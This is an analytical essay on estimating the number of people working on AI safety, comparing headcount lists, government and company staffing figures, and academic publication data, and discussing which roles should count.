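The 80,000 Hours scoring system supports him on the first point. A problem with 100 full-time workers scores 8 for neglectedness and one with 1,000 scores 6, so the change from 300 to 400 lowers the score by a quarter of a point. Even going from 200 to 1,000, the full width of Hilton's interval, lowers it by 1.4 points. When 80,000 Hours compares two problems' combined scores, it treats a difference of three points or less as a close call.

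The number of workers might not have affected the score. If staff numbers and spending give different scores, the instructions are to use the lower one. Hilton's profile put spending on the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, which scores about 6.6, while a workforce of 400 scores 6.8. On those figures, spending would determine the score unless there were more than 500 full-time workers.

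A reader named Sanjay asked Hilton how many people should be working on the problem, since the profile didn't make clear whether 80,000 Hours wanted 500 or 500,000. McAleese replied in 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, based on what similar problems had needed. By that standard, even the top of Hilton's interval is too low, which is another reason not to worry about the difference between 300 and 400.

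Hilton was less convincing when he said that the data would be hard to improve. A reader had already named four organisations that seemed to be missing from AI Watch, and adding them would have taken minutes. Matching names between AI Watch and the Alignment Forum would have taken a few hours and shown how many people each source missed. These improvements matter little for deciding whether AI safety is neglected, but a great deal for estimating growth by subtracting the 2022 figure from a later one.

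Hilton wanted his interval to reflect uncertainty about both the data and whether he had made the right judgement calls. He aimed for a range that would be true under many plausible definitions of working directly on the risk. He thought further research would do very little to narrow that range, since it would not settle what to count.

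## How judgements of relevance changed the totals

Deciding what to count is hardest for non-technical work. Most people at a company that builds interpretability tools work on safety, so an estimator mainly needs to know its headcount. An institute with 25 people who study AI and society could add anything from 2 to 25 FTEs, depending on its relevance share, the fraction of its staff or working time that the estimator considers AI safety work. On McAleese's 2025 list, five broad institutes and three government bodies account for 165 of the 489 non-technical FTEs.

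### The Leverhulme Centre on two lists

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence is a research institute at the University of Cambridge. In the first version of the 2022 list, McAleese gave it 10 FTEs, with low confidence and a range of 5 to 70. A commenter named Mauricio replied that the centre and another Cambridge institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), had at most a few non-technical safety researchers between them. Mauricio later added that Leverhulme's most relevant web page listed five people, one of whom was already counted under CSER and another of whom didn't seem to work on safety. McAleese counted 7 senior research fellows and 14 research fellows at the centre, noted that many of them worked at other organisations, and cut the entry to 5, then to 4 after another comment from Mauricio.

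In 2025 McAleese listed the centre at 25. Sean, a commenter who works there, pointed out that its research covers ethics, the humanities and AI governance in general. Sean guessed that about a quarter of it was relevant to governing transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society as much as the industrial revolution did. That quarter included AI:FAR, which studies the long-term effects of AI, and much of Kinds of Intelligence, a programme that mainly tests AI systems and uses the results to advise on policy. McAleese replied that the relevant fraction at each non-technical organisation was a guess, that some might be too high, and that this one could come down. The revised list still puts the centre at 25.

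Under a narrow rule, the centre grew from 4 FTEs to about 6 (a quarter of 25) in three years. Under a broad rule, it grew from 21 fellows to about 25 staff. McAleese's lists show a sixfold increase because the 2022 entry uses the narrow rule and the 2025 entry seems to use the broad one.

### Mauricio's objections in 2022

Mauricio's first comment came about seven hours after McAleese published the 2022 post. The non-technical total was then 93, and Mauricio thought that eight of the organisations had far too many people:

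| Organisation | First entry | Mauricio's view | Final entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 10 | A few | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | About 3 | 4 |
| GoodAI | 10 | A few at most | Moved to the technical list |
| Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | 10 | 0 | Removed |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 5 | 0 | Removed |
| Leverhulme Centre and CSER | 15 | A few at most | 7 |
| Future of Life Institute | 5 | A few at most | 4 |
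| Total | 65 | About 14 | 25 |

Mauricio estimated that these cuts lowered the total from 93 to about 42. Adding 8 people at Rethink Priorities and perhaps 5 at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, raised it to about 55.

McAleese first answered that Mauricio's estimate "seems more accurate than mine", then went through the organisations again and deleted the Stanford and Berkeley groups. McAleese also moved the 10 FTEs at GoodAI, a company whose research plan didn't mention policy, from the non-technical list to the technical one. This lowered the non-technical total without changing the overall estimate of 400.

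Mauricio then asked McAleese to recheck the entries for CSER, Leverhulme and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI and other technologies. CSER's page listed many affiliates, advisers and co-founders but only about three research staff. McAleese found three full-time researchers and four affiliates there, and at first kept the entry at 5. Mauricio pointed out that all three institutes were still at 5, and thought readers needed accurate numbers. McAleese then changed CSER to 3 and the other two to 4 each.

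McAleese accepted much of the criticism and cut 40 of the 65 FTEs counted at the eight organisations, but the published total was still 86. Two thirds of the remaining gap between 86 and 55 comes from other rows. McAleese had added 5 people each at OpenAI and DeepMind, and a new row of 10 for people outside the listed organisations, a figure Mauricio thought should be about 4.

The main disagreement that Mauricio and McAleese didn't resolve was over CSET. Mauricio said it wasn't focused on AI safety and, citing a private source, that it had well under 10 safety-focused researchers. McAleese kept the entry at 10 because CSET seemed to have a core group of about 5 researchers and 20 to 30 others, and had produced over 20 publications that year, about half of them related to AI governance. High productivity is a poor reason to raise an FTE figure. The same evidence could support 5 FTEs if only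 the core group is counted, or roughly 12 to 18 if half of everyone's time is counted. Mauricio was also using a stricter test, since plenty of AI governance research has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

The argument about the Future of Life Institute was over the type of work. Mauricio thought it did more policy and field-building than research, and found about two researchers on its team page. McAleese counted five people working on AI policy and governance. Both descriptions could be accurate. The 2025 list puts the institute under advocacy, with 10 FTEs.

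### Reweighting the 2025 list

Sean expected other broad institutes to resemble Leverhulme, and named the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, as an example. The AI Now Institute, an American group that studies the social effects of AI and the power of AI companies, seems a reasonable addition. McAleese's list gives these two 15 FTEs each, which makes 55 with Leverhulme's 25. Counting all three at a quarter weight would reduce their 55 to about 14, and the non-technical total from 489 to 448.

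The drop is only 8 per cent. The exact weight also makes little difference. Counting Leverhulme at a quarter and leaving out Ada Lovelace and AI Now would give 440. Applying the quarter weight to CSET as well, as Mauricio's objections might suggest, would give 433.

Excluding government bodies lowers the total more. The European AI Office has 50 FTEs on the non-technical list, the UK AI Security Institute 25 and the American centre 10. Without them the total falls from 489 to 404, or to 363 if the three broad institutes are also counted at a quarter weight. Officials who work on catastrophic risks belong in a measure of neglectedness as much as campaigners do, but the government bodies have even more varied duties than the broad institutes, and official staff figures don't match McAleese's entries.

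### What governments say about their staff

The European AI Office, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, had more than 125 staff at about the time of McAleese's count, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The count's entry of 50 therefore covers at most two fifths of them. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, and only one is called "AI Safety". The others include units for robotics, health and "AI for Societal Good".

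The safety unit has probably never had 50 people. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for enforcement at 36 people in July 2026. A few days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The 36 and the 38 may be largely the same people. Adding 38 new members to the safety unit should have brought it to more than 70 by the autumn, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a New York Times article that still gave about 40.

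McAleese may also have included some of the office's regulation and compliance staff, in which case 50 could be about right. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, grouped compliance with safety when he argued that the two units alone needed at least 200 people, as Transformer reported. The entry's place on the non-technical list is more doubtful, because most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

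McAleese's figures for the UK AI Security Institute look too low. The institute said in August 2025 that it had around 250 staff, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. McAleese's two entries add up to 75 FTEs, or 30 per cent of the institute. Its job is to study the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, so its relevance share should be far higher than the AI Office's. The roughly 160 non-technical staff include policy and strategy teams as well as an operations team, and the operations staff belong outside the count because their roles are complementary.

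Press reports can mislead anyone trying to check these numbers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the institute's staff at roughly 100, nine months after it had reported 250. The institute mentions more than 100 technical staff on its website, so the newspaper may have mistaken the number of technical staff for the total.

The count for the American body is the hardest to check. The body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it "tiny" and puts its annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If its staff were also an eighth the size, it would have about 30 people, but the two bodies may divide their budgets very differently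 between salaries, computing and grants. The 10 people McAleese counts could be the whole centre or a third of it.

Even with a staff figure, an estimator would have to decide how much of the centre's work is relevant. The centre evaluates AI systems for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, according to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also assesses foreign competitors' systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. Testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons fits most definitions of AI safety, but opposing another country's AI rules could increase the risk, depending on the rules.

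The table shows how the non-technical total changes with different choices. Of these totals, McAleese published only 489; the others are recalculated from the rows of McAleese's list. The last column counts all 125 people at the AI Office and all 160 non-technical staff at the UK institute, and keeps the American centre at 10.

| Treatment of broad institutes | No government staff | Government entries as listed | All government staff |
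|---|---|---|---|
| As listed | 404 | 489 | 699 |
| Leverhulme, Ada Lovelace and AI Now at a quarter | 363 | 448 | 658 |
| CSET at a quarter as well | 348 | 433 | 643 |

The highest total is twice the lowest, although every cell covers the same organisations and the same staff. A total near 450 is easier to defend than either extreme, because the broad institutes deserve a discount, and if the AI Office entry is a little high and the British one is low, those two errors partly cancel. McAleese could make these choices clearer by listing each organisation's total staff and relevance share in separate columns. A reader who disagreed with the share for Leverhulme could then replace it without having to guess whether 25 was the whole institute.

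### Who should count

Hilton's rule of counting only time spent directly on existential risk would exclude much of the work at these institutes. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours estimate who objected to leaving out technically indistinguishable research also thought that emphasising how few people met this rule could do harm by encouraging an "us-vs-them" attitude. More AI researchers were independently becoming worried about the risk, and the commenter wanted the field to welcome them but feared they would hear that their work didn't count.

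The commenter also doubted that the people counted knew which work reduced the risk most. There was little agreement on this, and some of it might have come from people in a small community mostly listening to each other.

Hilton could mostly address the worry about division by keeping the same estimate and saying more prominently that many other people do useful work. The point about indistinguishable work is more serious because it affects the estimate itself. Suppose two researchers spend a year making image-recognition systems harder to fool, one at a safety non-profit and the other at a robotics laboratory that wants to prevent factory accidents. They publish similar methods that anyone can use. A count based on their aims includes only the first researcher, but a count used to predict technical progress should include both.

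The case for the narrow count depends on how the two researchers would respond if their methods turned out to be useless for more advanced systems. The one at the non-profit would have a reason to look for another way to reduce the risk, while the one at the robotics laboratory could carry on, because the methods would still prevent accidents. Someone choosing a career needs to know how many people are looking for gaps in the work on catastrophic risk and trying to fill them, and a broad count would hide how few there are. A broad count would also be hard to limit, since almost any research that makes software more reliable could help a little.

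The commenter suggested working out more clearly which research is especially useful for preventing an existential catastrophe, and seeking agreement on this beyond the existing community, but didn't propose a larger number. Estimators could then judge relevance by the content of the work, so they would count both researchers in the example or neither. This seems better than relying on motives, which are hard to determine from a staff page.

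Non-technical work is often easier to judge by its content. A paper on copyright is easy to tell from one about keeping control of advanced AI, even if the same institute publishes both. The difficulty of telling safety work from other work is therefore a weaker reason to count every researcher at Leverhulme than to count every academic who studies the robustness of neural networks.

Some readers, such as Sean in the comment about Leverhulme, have complained that McAleese's lists are too broad because they include people whose main concern is AI ethics or nearer-term harm. In 2023 another reader, Tristan Williams, asked McAleese how many of the people in the 2022 count worked mainly on long-term risks, and doubted that even OpenAI had 10 people who did so full time. McAleese answered Williams's other question, about the number of research papers, but not this one. The 2022 definition already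 excluded nearer-term problems, so Williams was in effect asking whether the count followed its own definition.

Others wanted the 2025 list to be broader. Ben, the academic who had questioned the total of 1,100, suggested that the list should perhaps include American university programmes on "responsible AI", depending on the definition. Another commenter agreed and pointed to a large social-science literature on governing AI to prevent existential risks. These complaints are compatible with Sean's, because a list can include too many people at a well-known institute and also omit a law professor who works full-time on catastrophic risk. The two errors might cancel in the total, but the list would still be inaccurate about who does the work.

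Some policy work also serves several aims at once. The AI Act's rules cover sexually explicit fakes and the labelling of AI-generated images as well as loss of control and biological weapons, McNeil reported. According to Stan, the AI Office can demand documents from companies, run its own evaluations and request access to their most advanced models. An official who spends a week checking whether a company has tested its model properly may be reducing several of these risks at once, so there is no way to record how much of that week was spent on AI safety.

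## Safety staff inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies also divide their time between safety and other work, and published counts of them differ even more than those of government staff. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that OpenAI had 25 FTEs working on safety, 15 in technical roles and 10 in governance. In May 2026, a member of OpenAI's board told a court that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. OpenAI hired some of them during those eight months, but most of the difference comes from which jobs each source counts.

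### The companies on McAleese's lists

McAleese counted technical safety staff at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic in both 2022 and 2025, and listed a new team at Meta in 2025.

| Company | Technical FTEs, 2022 | Range given in 2022 | Technical FTEs, 2025 | Non-technical FTEs, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 5–60 | 30 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 20 | 5–50 | 15 | 10 |
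| Anthropic | 15 | 5–40 | 40 | No row |
| Meta | – | – | 5 | No row |

The technical total for the first three companies rose from 55 to 85. But each 2025 figure is within the range McAleese gave for that company in 2022, so the lists can't show whether any one company's safety staff grew or shrank. McAleese's evidence also changed. The 2022 estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI drew on the number of people who had written safety papers there, while the 2025 estimates are based partly on what each company said it was researching.

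One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* was surprised that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had so few technical safety researchers, and asked how McAleese had arrived at the numbers. McAleese had looked at research agendas and published work, and estimated how many people were behind them. The count included teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability", such as Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. McAleese knew of only a few such teams at the two companies, but accepted that the figures might be too low because both companies were growing fast. Another reader thought that Google DeepMind's safety team now had more than 40 people, compared with McAleese's 30, but gave no source. The revised table still has 30.

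Like the 2022 author counts, this method misses people who don't publish, such as those who build filters to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions. McAleese also noted that many employees might work on safety only some of the time. If 300 engineers at one company each spent a tenth of their time on it, they would add 30 FTEs, twice the figure in OpenAI's technical row, but they wouldn't appear on any team page.

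Anthropic's 40 looks low for another reason. McAleese files the company under "Interpretability", but it has other safety research groups. One is the Alignment Science team, led by Jan Leike, according to 苗 (2026), in *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Another is Safeguards Research, whose head resigned in February 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a strongly critical blog post. McAleese's table gives each organisation only one category, so the 40 may well include people outside interpretability. Even so, 40 FTEs across three groups would average only about 13 per group.

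The non-technical list has no row for Anthropic or for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Sean, the commenter from the Leverhulme Centre, couldn't see why *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* included Google DeepMind but not the other companies with safety or governance teams, and thought it should include all of them or none. He overlooked OpenAI, which is on both lists, but he was right that Anthropic's policy staff were missing. McAleese promised to add more companies, but the revised table still has only OpenAI and DeepMind. Adding 10 FTEs for Anthropic, the same number as for each of the other two, would raise the overall total by less than one per cent, so the omission matters mainly when comparing the companies.

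### Olson's tally of 373

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made a much higher count of company staff in March 2026. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, and called the calculation behind this "a rough estimate". The numbers come from Mentat's summary of her column, *Safety's rounding error*, which gives about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent of more than 11,000 employees. The summary lists roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and says the counting method is undisclosed.

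If the figures for OpenAI and xAI are part of the 373, about 170 people remain for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

| Company | McAleese, September 2025 | Olson, March 2026 | Olson's figure divided by McAleese's |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | About 200 | 8 |
| Anthropic and Google DeepMind | 80 | About 170 | 2.1 |
| xAI | No row | 2 or 3 | – |
| All four | 105 | About 373 | 3.6 |

The overall ratio would be 4.4 if McAleese's total included only the technical rows. OpenAI accounts for about two thirds of the gap between the two totals. The estimates for Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ by a factor of two, which is no more than one would expect when two outsiders guess at the staff of private companies.

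The board member's testimony supports the figure for OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, testified on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there worked on safety, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. Kolter was a defence witness, and a large number helped OpenAI's case because Musk accused it of putting profit before safety, whereas a small number would have helped Olson's argument that AI companies have too few safety staff. Their agreement makes 200 more credible as a headcount of OpenAI's safety teams, though Mentat doesn't make clear whether the 200 came from Olson's tally or from other reporting, and both figures could have come from the company.

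OpenAI's overall growth explains little of the difference from McAleese's figure of 25. A reader of McAleese's post quoted a passage that put OpenAI at about 3,000 employees in 2025, and Intelligibberish gives about 4,500 for March 2026. If the safety teams had grown at the same rate as the company, 25 people would have become 37 or 38.

Olson's idea of safety also seems broader than McAleese's. Her column opens with AI's errors, the lack of testing in real use and the harm to people's mental health, none of which has to involve a catastrophe. But Intelligibberish described her count as the number of people whose job is to prevent "catastrophic harm". Readers who see that description could easily compare her figure with Hilton's estimate of 400, which covered only work on existential risk.

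### Which jobs count as safety

Kolter's testimony gives some idea of what the 200 people do. This table is based on the descriptions in The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), and the last column applies McAleese's 2025 criteria to those descriptions.

| OpenAI team | Its work | Fit with McAleese's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Helping to train models to act in line with human values | Good |
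| Preparedness | Applying the company's framework for severe risks | Good |
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Partial |
| Model policy | Developing the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave | Possible, as non-technical work |
| Investigations | Not described | Unclear |

KTVU lists a "model team" where The Verge Today lists the alignment team, probably because one reporter misheard. Neither gives the size of any single team, so it is impossible to add up only the relevant teams.

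It is also hard to tell from a job title whether someone works on AI safety. Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, but one might test whether it will help someone grow a dangerous virus and another whether it will insult a customer. Trust and safety staff enforce a company's rules for users, which cover fraud and harassment as well as attempts to build weapons. Kolter said that OpenAI's safeguards include monitoring how people use its models after release, and the same monitoring system could catch both spammers and bomb-makers.

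McAleese's figure of 25 for OpenAI is hard to believe, because it would mean that seven out of every eight people in the company's safety teams do work that falls outside the count. McAleese's technical list includes work on misuse and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's rules. It also includes security firms such as Lakera, so people who protect OpenAI's models from attack should count as well. Even if only half of the 200 met McAleese's criteria, OpenAI would have 100 FTEs, four times as many as on the lists.

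McAleese's narrower description covers only teams that work full-time on advancing the research, which would justify a lower figure. It excludes people who apply known methods to the next product, as a count of researchers should. But the total of 1,100 also includes officials, campaigners and security firms, so company staff are counted more strictly than much of the rest of the list. Replacing McAleese's 105 with Olson's 373 would raise the total to about 1,370. Some of the 373 surely work on everyday harms, so the better figure is probably between 1,100 and 1,370, before any correction for the rest of the list.

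Both sources leave out most people who do safety work without belonging to a safety team. Arb Research's estimate of more than 500 FTEs on iterative alignment, the routine training that shapes a model's behaviour, is higher than Olson's total for all safety work at the four companies. The estimates are compatible if the teams that prepare models for release do much of this training. Whether to count it as AI safety work depends on whether making today's models behave well also helps to control more capable ones, and researchers disagree about that.

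Employees outside safety teams can also affect how careful a company is. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that researchers and other employees said they had helped push OpenAI away from resisting regulation and towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI later supported a California bill for independent audits. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". That is nearly three times Olson's tally, but signing a petition takes too little time to add to a count of FTEs. Persuading an employer to support a law is closer to the work of ControlAI's staff, whom McAleese counts, but neither of McAleese's lists includes researchers who do this alongside their main work.

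### When a company closes a team

OpenAI has closed or merged several safety teams since 2023. According to 苗, it founded the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways to align systems more intelligent than people, and dissolved it in May 2024. Leike, who had co-led the team, complained that computing power and other resources had gone to product teams instead.

The team had about 20 people, according to a comment on McAleese's 2022 post that cited Leike. The commenter thought OpenAI's earlier team on the subject had only 5 to 10, so McAleese's 2022 figure of 20 for OpenAI probably included people elsewhere in the company who had written safety papers. A former researcher told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. McAleese counts 20 people at OpenAI in 2022 and 15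 in 2025, but the number probably rose with Superalignment and then fell sharply between the two counts, rather than declining slowly.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work. Kolter testified that other teams were now doing some of the research from two dissolved teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, according to The Verge Today, though "some" could mean most of it or very little. Rosie Campbell, who belonged to AGI Readiness in 2024, also testified. She said the team thought about the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. One concern was that a few companies might control most of the world's AI capability. Work like this is easy to lose in a reorganisation because it doesn't produce a model or filter that another team needs.

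A count can overstate the loss when a company dissolves its safety team. Suppose the team has 20 full-time members. Ten take full-time safety jobs at other organisations, and the other ten join product teams, where they spend half their time on their old research. The field has gone from 20 FTEs to 15. An estimator who looks only for named safety teams will find the ten who left but miss the ten who stayed, and will report that the field has halved. If the estimator also hasn't heard of the organisations that hired the first ten, the count will include none of the 20.

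Several of the people who left OpenAI stayed in the field. 苗 names Leike and Andrea Vallone, who both joined Anthropic, and Miles Brundage and Steven Adler, who went to non-profits concerned with AI safety. Moves between listed employers shouldn't change the total if the estimator updates both rows at the same time, but moves to new organisations are easier to miss. According to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Guidelight isn't on McAleese's 2025 list, possibly because it didn't exist yet.

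OpenAI dissolved another team, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, after about 16 months. 苗 writes that the company moved the team's six members into research and product teams, while Intelligibberish counts seven members. The seventh is probably the team's leader, Josh Achiam, who became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and left the company in July. Seven people are nearly half of McAleese's estimate of OpenAI's technical safety staff but only 3.5 per cent of the 200 people Kolter counted three months after the team closed, so the choice of estimate changes how large the closure looks.

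OpenAI's latest reorganisation could make its safety staff even harder to count. Johannes Heidecke, who led the safety systems team, left in July 2026. 苗 calls him the sixth senior safety leader to leave the company in two years. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then put all the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the former head of alignment, whose new title covers both research and safety. Chen said this would bring safety into important decisions about models and products earlier. If that happens, more safety work will take place in mixed teams, and estimates based on team names will miss more of it. A departure like Heidecke's lowers the headcount by only one, but it may greatly affect what the remaining 200 do.

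### Safety staff and total staff

A company's safety staff can grow while their share of the workforce shrinks. On McAleese's lists, technical safety staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 55 per cent between 2022 and 2025, or about 16 per cent a year. The companies grew faster. According to the passage quoted by McAleese's reader, OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021, a tenth of its size in 2025, and Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled. Tripling in four years means growing by about 32 per cent a year. The reader concluded that work on making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40 per cent a year, compared with 21 per cent for technical safety work across McAleese's whole list.

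The gap between growth in safety staff and growth in total staff was largest at OpenAI, where McAleese's estimate of technical safety staff fell while the company grew tenfold. The estimate for Anthropic rose from 15 to 40, nearly as fast as the company's total staff, which tripled. The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size. If McAleese missed more safety staff in 2025 than in 2022, because companies had moved them into product teams or stopped publishing their work, the estimates would understate the growth.

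Mixing the two kinds of count would be worse, because the difference between them doesn't measure growth. Comparing McAleese's 20 for OpenAI in 2022 with Kolter's 200 in 2026 would suggest that safety staff had grown tenfold, and comparing McAleese's 15 in 2025 with the same 200 would suggest a thirteenfold rise in eight months. OpenAI's safety share in spring 2026 was about 4.4 per cent on Kolter's count, but nobody made a comparable count in 2022, so it is unknown whether the share had risen or fallen.

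Intelligibberish reported that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. To keep safety staff at 4.4 per cent of employees, OpenAI would need about 355, which is 155 more than Kolter counted in May. The new jobs were to be in product development, engineering, research and sales. Some of the new researchers could work on safety, so the plan doesn't show that the share would fall.

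Anthropic has grown even faster. It had roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026, according to an earlier column by Olson quoted in the blog post *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026). Intelligibberish gave only 1,500 a month later, so even the total is uncertain. By November it had more than 5,000, Nolan reported. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. The safety share of its publications has also fallen, according to *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*.

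Anthropic's workforce grew to two and a half times its size in nine months, so its safety staff would have had to grow as fast to keep their share. Olson's tally is too early to show whether they did, but it puts an upper limit on their share at the start. The tally leaves 170 people for Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. If all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up 8.5 per cent of its 2,000 employees. McAleese's figure of 40 would have been 2 per cent. Without further safety hiring, the share would have fallen by November to at most 3.4 per cent using Olson's tally, or 0.8 per cent using McAleese's figure.

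## Universities and published papers as evidence

University researchers are harder to find than company staff, because much of their safety work happens in groups that don't call it that. McAleese agreed with Ben, the academic who had questioned the 2025 total, that it missed people such as the "LLM researcher" who works on safety for part of the week. Ben replied that it also missed researchers who work more or less entirely on safety without using the label or belonging to an organisation that does. Each of them would add a whole FTE to the total.

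Whether a group is counted can depend more on its label than on its work. Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* used the Stanford Center for AI Safety as an example of relevant research outside the usual safety community, because the centre covered many of the same topics without mentioning alignment or artificial general intelligence. McAleese's 2025 list includes the centre, with 20 FTEs. A group doing the same research under the name "trustworthy machine learning" would be much easier to miss.

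Publication data suggest that Ben was right to point to Chinese institutes and to American "responsible AI" programmes, such as one at Carnegie Mellon University. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, trained a model to identify safety articles in a large collection of academic literature. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford publish the most safety articles. The only Carnegie Mellon group on McAleese's technical list is Vincent Conitzer's, with 8 FTEs.

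Later figures from ETO show 11,829 English-language safety articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, and 6,772 with Chinese authors. China's output is therefore more than half of America's, even though the count excludes articles published only in Chinese. On McAleese's technical list, the one group at a Chinese institution has 10 of about 600 active FTEs. The non-technical list has a few more, including 10 at the China AI Safety and Development Association and 5 at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

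The number of these articles can't be converted directly into a number of people missing from the estimates, because ETO defines safety research broadly, as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. A study of why a medical scanner's software fails at a new hospital would qualify. An estimator can use the data to decide where to look for uncounted researchers, but not to calculate how many to add.

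### Leech's case for counting academia

Leech made a broader version of Ben's argument in 2020. 80,000 Hours had written in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe, and such figures had helped convince Leech to prioritise the problem. Leech came to think these estimates were too low because they left out academics whose work helps with safety, even if that isn't why they do it.

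Leech multiplied the number of academic computer scientists working on AI by the share of their work that helps with controlling artificial general intelligence. The formula for that share is:

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims to make current systems safe. CS is the fraction of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the fraction of short-term safety research that also helps in the long term. The first half of the formula covers capabilities researchers whose work happens to help, and the second half covers people working on the safety of current systems.

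To take some invented values, suppose 100,000 academics spend 90 per cent of their research time on capabilities and 2 per cent on short-term safety. Suppose also that 5 per cent of the capabilities work helps with short-term safety, and that 10 per cent of all the work that helps with short-term safety also helps in the long term. The relevant share is then 0.65 per cent, or the work of 650 full-time researchers. Capabilities research accounts for 450 of them, so most of the total comes from people who aren't trying to work on safety.

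Leech then assumed that this work is 80 per cent less effective per unit than work aimed directly at the problem, which reduces the 650 to the equivalent of 130 dedicated researchers. For comparison, a review of the safety literature for 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or near the effective altruism movement. Leech concluded from the original model that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the movement's. The model left out industry and other academic disciplines. It also left out the best-known university safety groups, which Leech had already counted as part of the movement.

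The result depends heavily on SL, which multiplies both halves of the formula. Here it varies while the other invented values stay the same:

| Short-term safety work that helps in the long term | Relevant work, in full-time researchers | Equivalent after the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 | 13 |
| 10% | 650 | 130 |
| 30% | 1,950 | 390 |

Nobody knows which row is most accurate. Leech noted that if short-term and long-term safety turned out to be separate problems, the relevant share would be near zero.

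Most critics focused on the discount. A commenter named Buck thought alignment probably needs focused attention, so people working on other things will rarely help with its core problems. Buck guessed that the movement's researchers did about 70 per cent of the work by value. If there were 110 of them, academia's 30 per cent would equal the work of about 47 such researchers. With 650 relevant academics, the discount would then have to be about 93 per cent. Another commenter, Vojta, asked how much less useful research becomes when its author has never heard of the existential risk, and would not have been surprised by a loss of either 10 or 98 per cent.

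Leech also looked for academic research that had helped and listed nine examples from about two decades, including adversarial training and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goals from their behaviour. The post then named two contributions that the safety community had made in 2019 alone and that seemed more important. Buck pointed out that this fitted poorly with the claim that the two groups were similarly productive. Leech later wrote that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

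That verdict seems fair, but the discount matters much less for counting people than for judging how neglected the field is. An academic whose work is only a fifth as useful is still one person working full time. The relevant share is a harder problem for a headcount, and Leech had to guess it. Published papers offer some direct evidence about that share.

### Safety papers at the main conferences

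Researchers in machine learning publish much of their best work at conferences. A public dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three of the largest, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Its compilers used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify each paper as about AI safety or not, based on its title and abstract. They found 2,328 safety papers, or 4.2 per cent of the total.

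The category covers the safety of the most advanced systems and the risk that they pursue the wrong goals. Papers on truthfulness, on reliability and explanation, and on ethics and fairness are in other categories. The compilers call the boundaries between categories fuzzy. They published their rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper, so anyone can check a decision, but their announcement gives no error rate.

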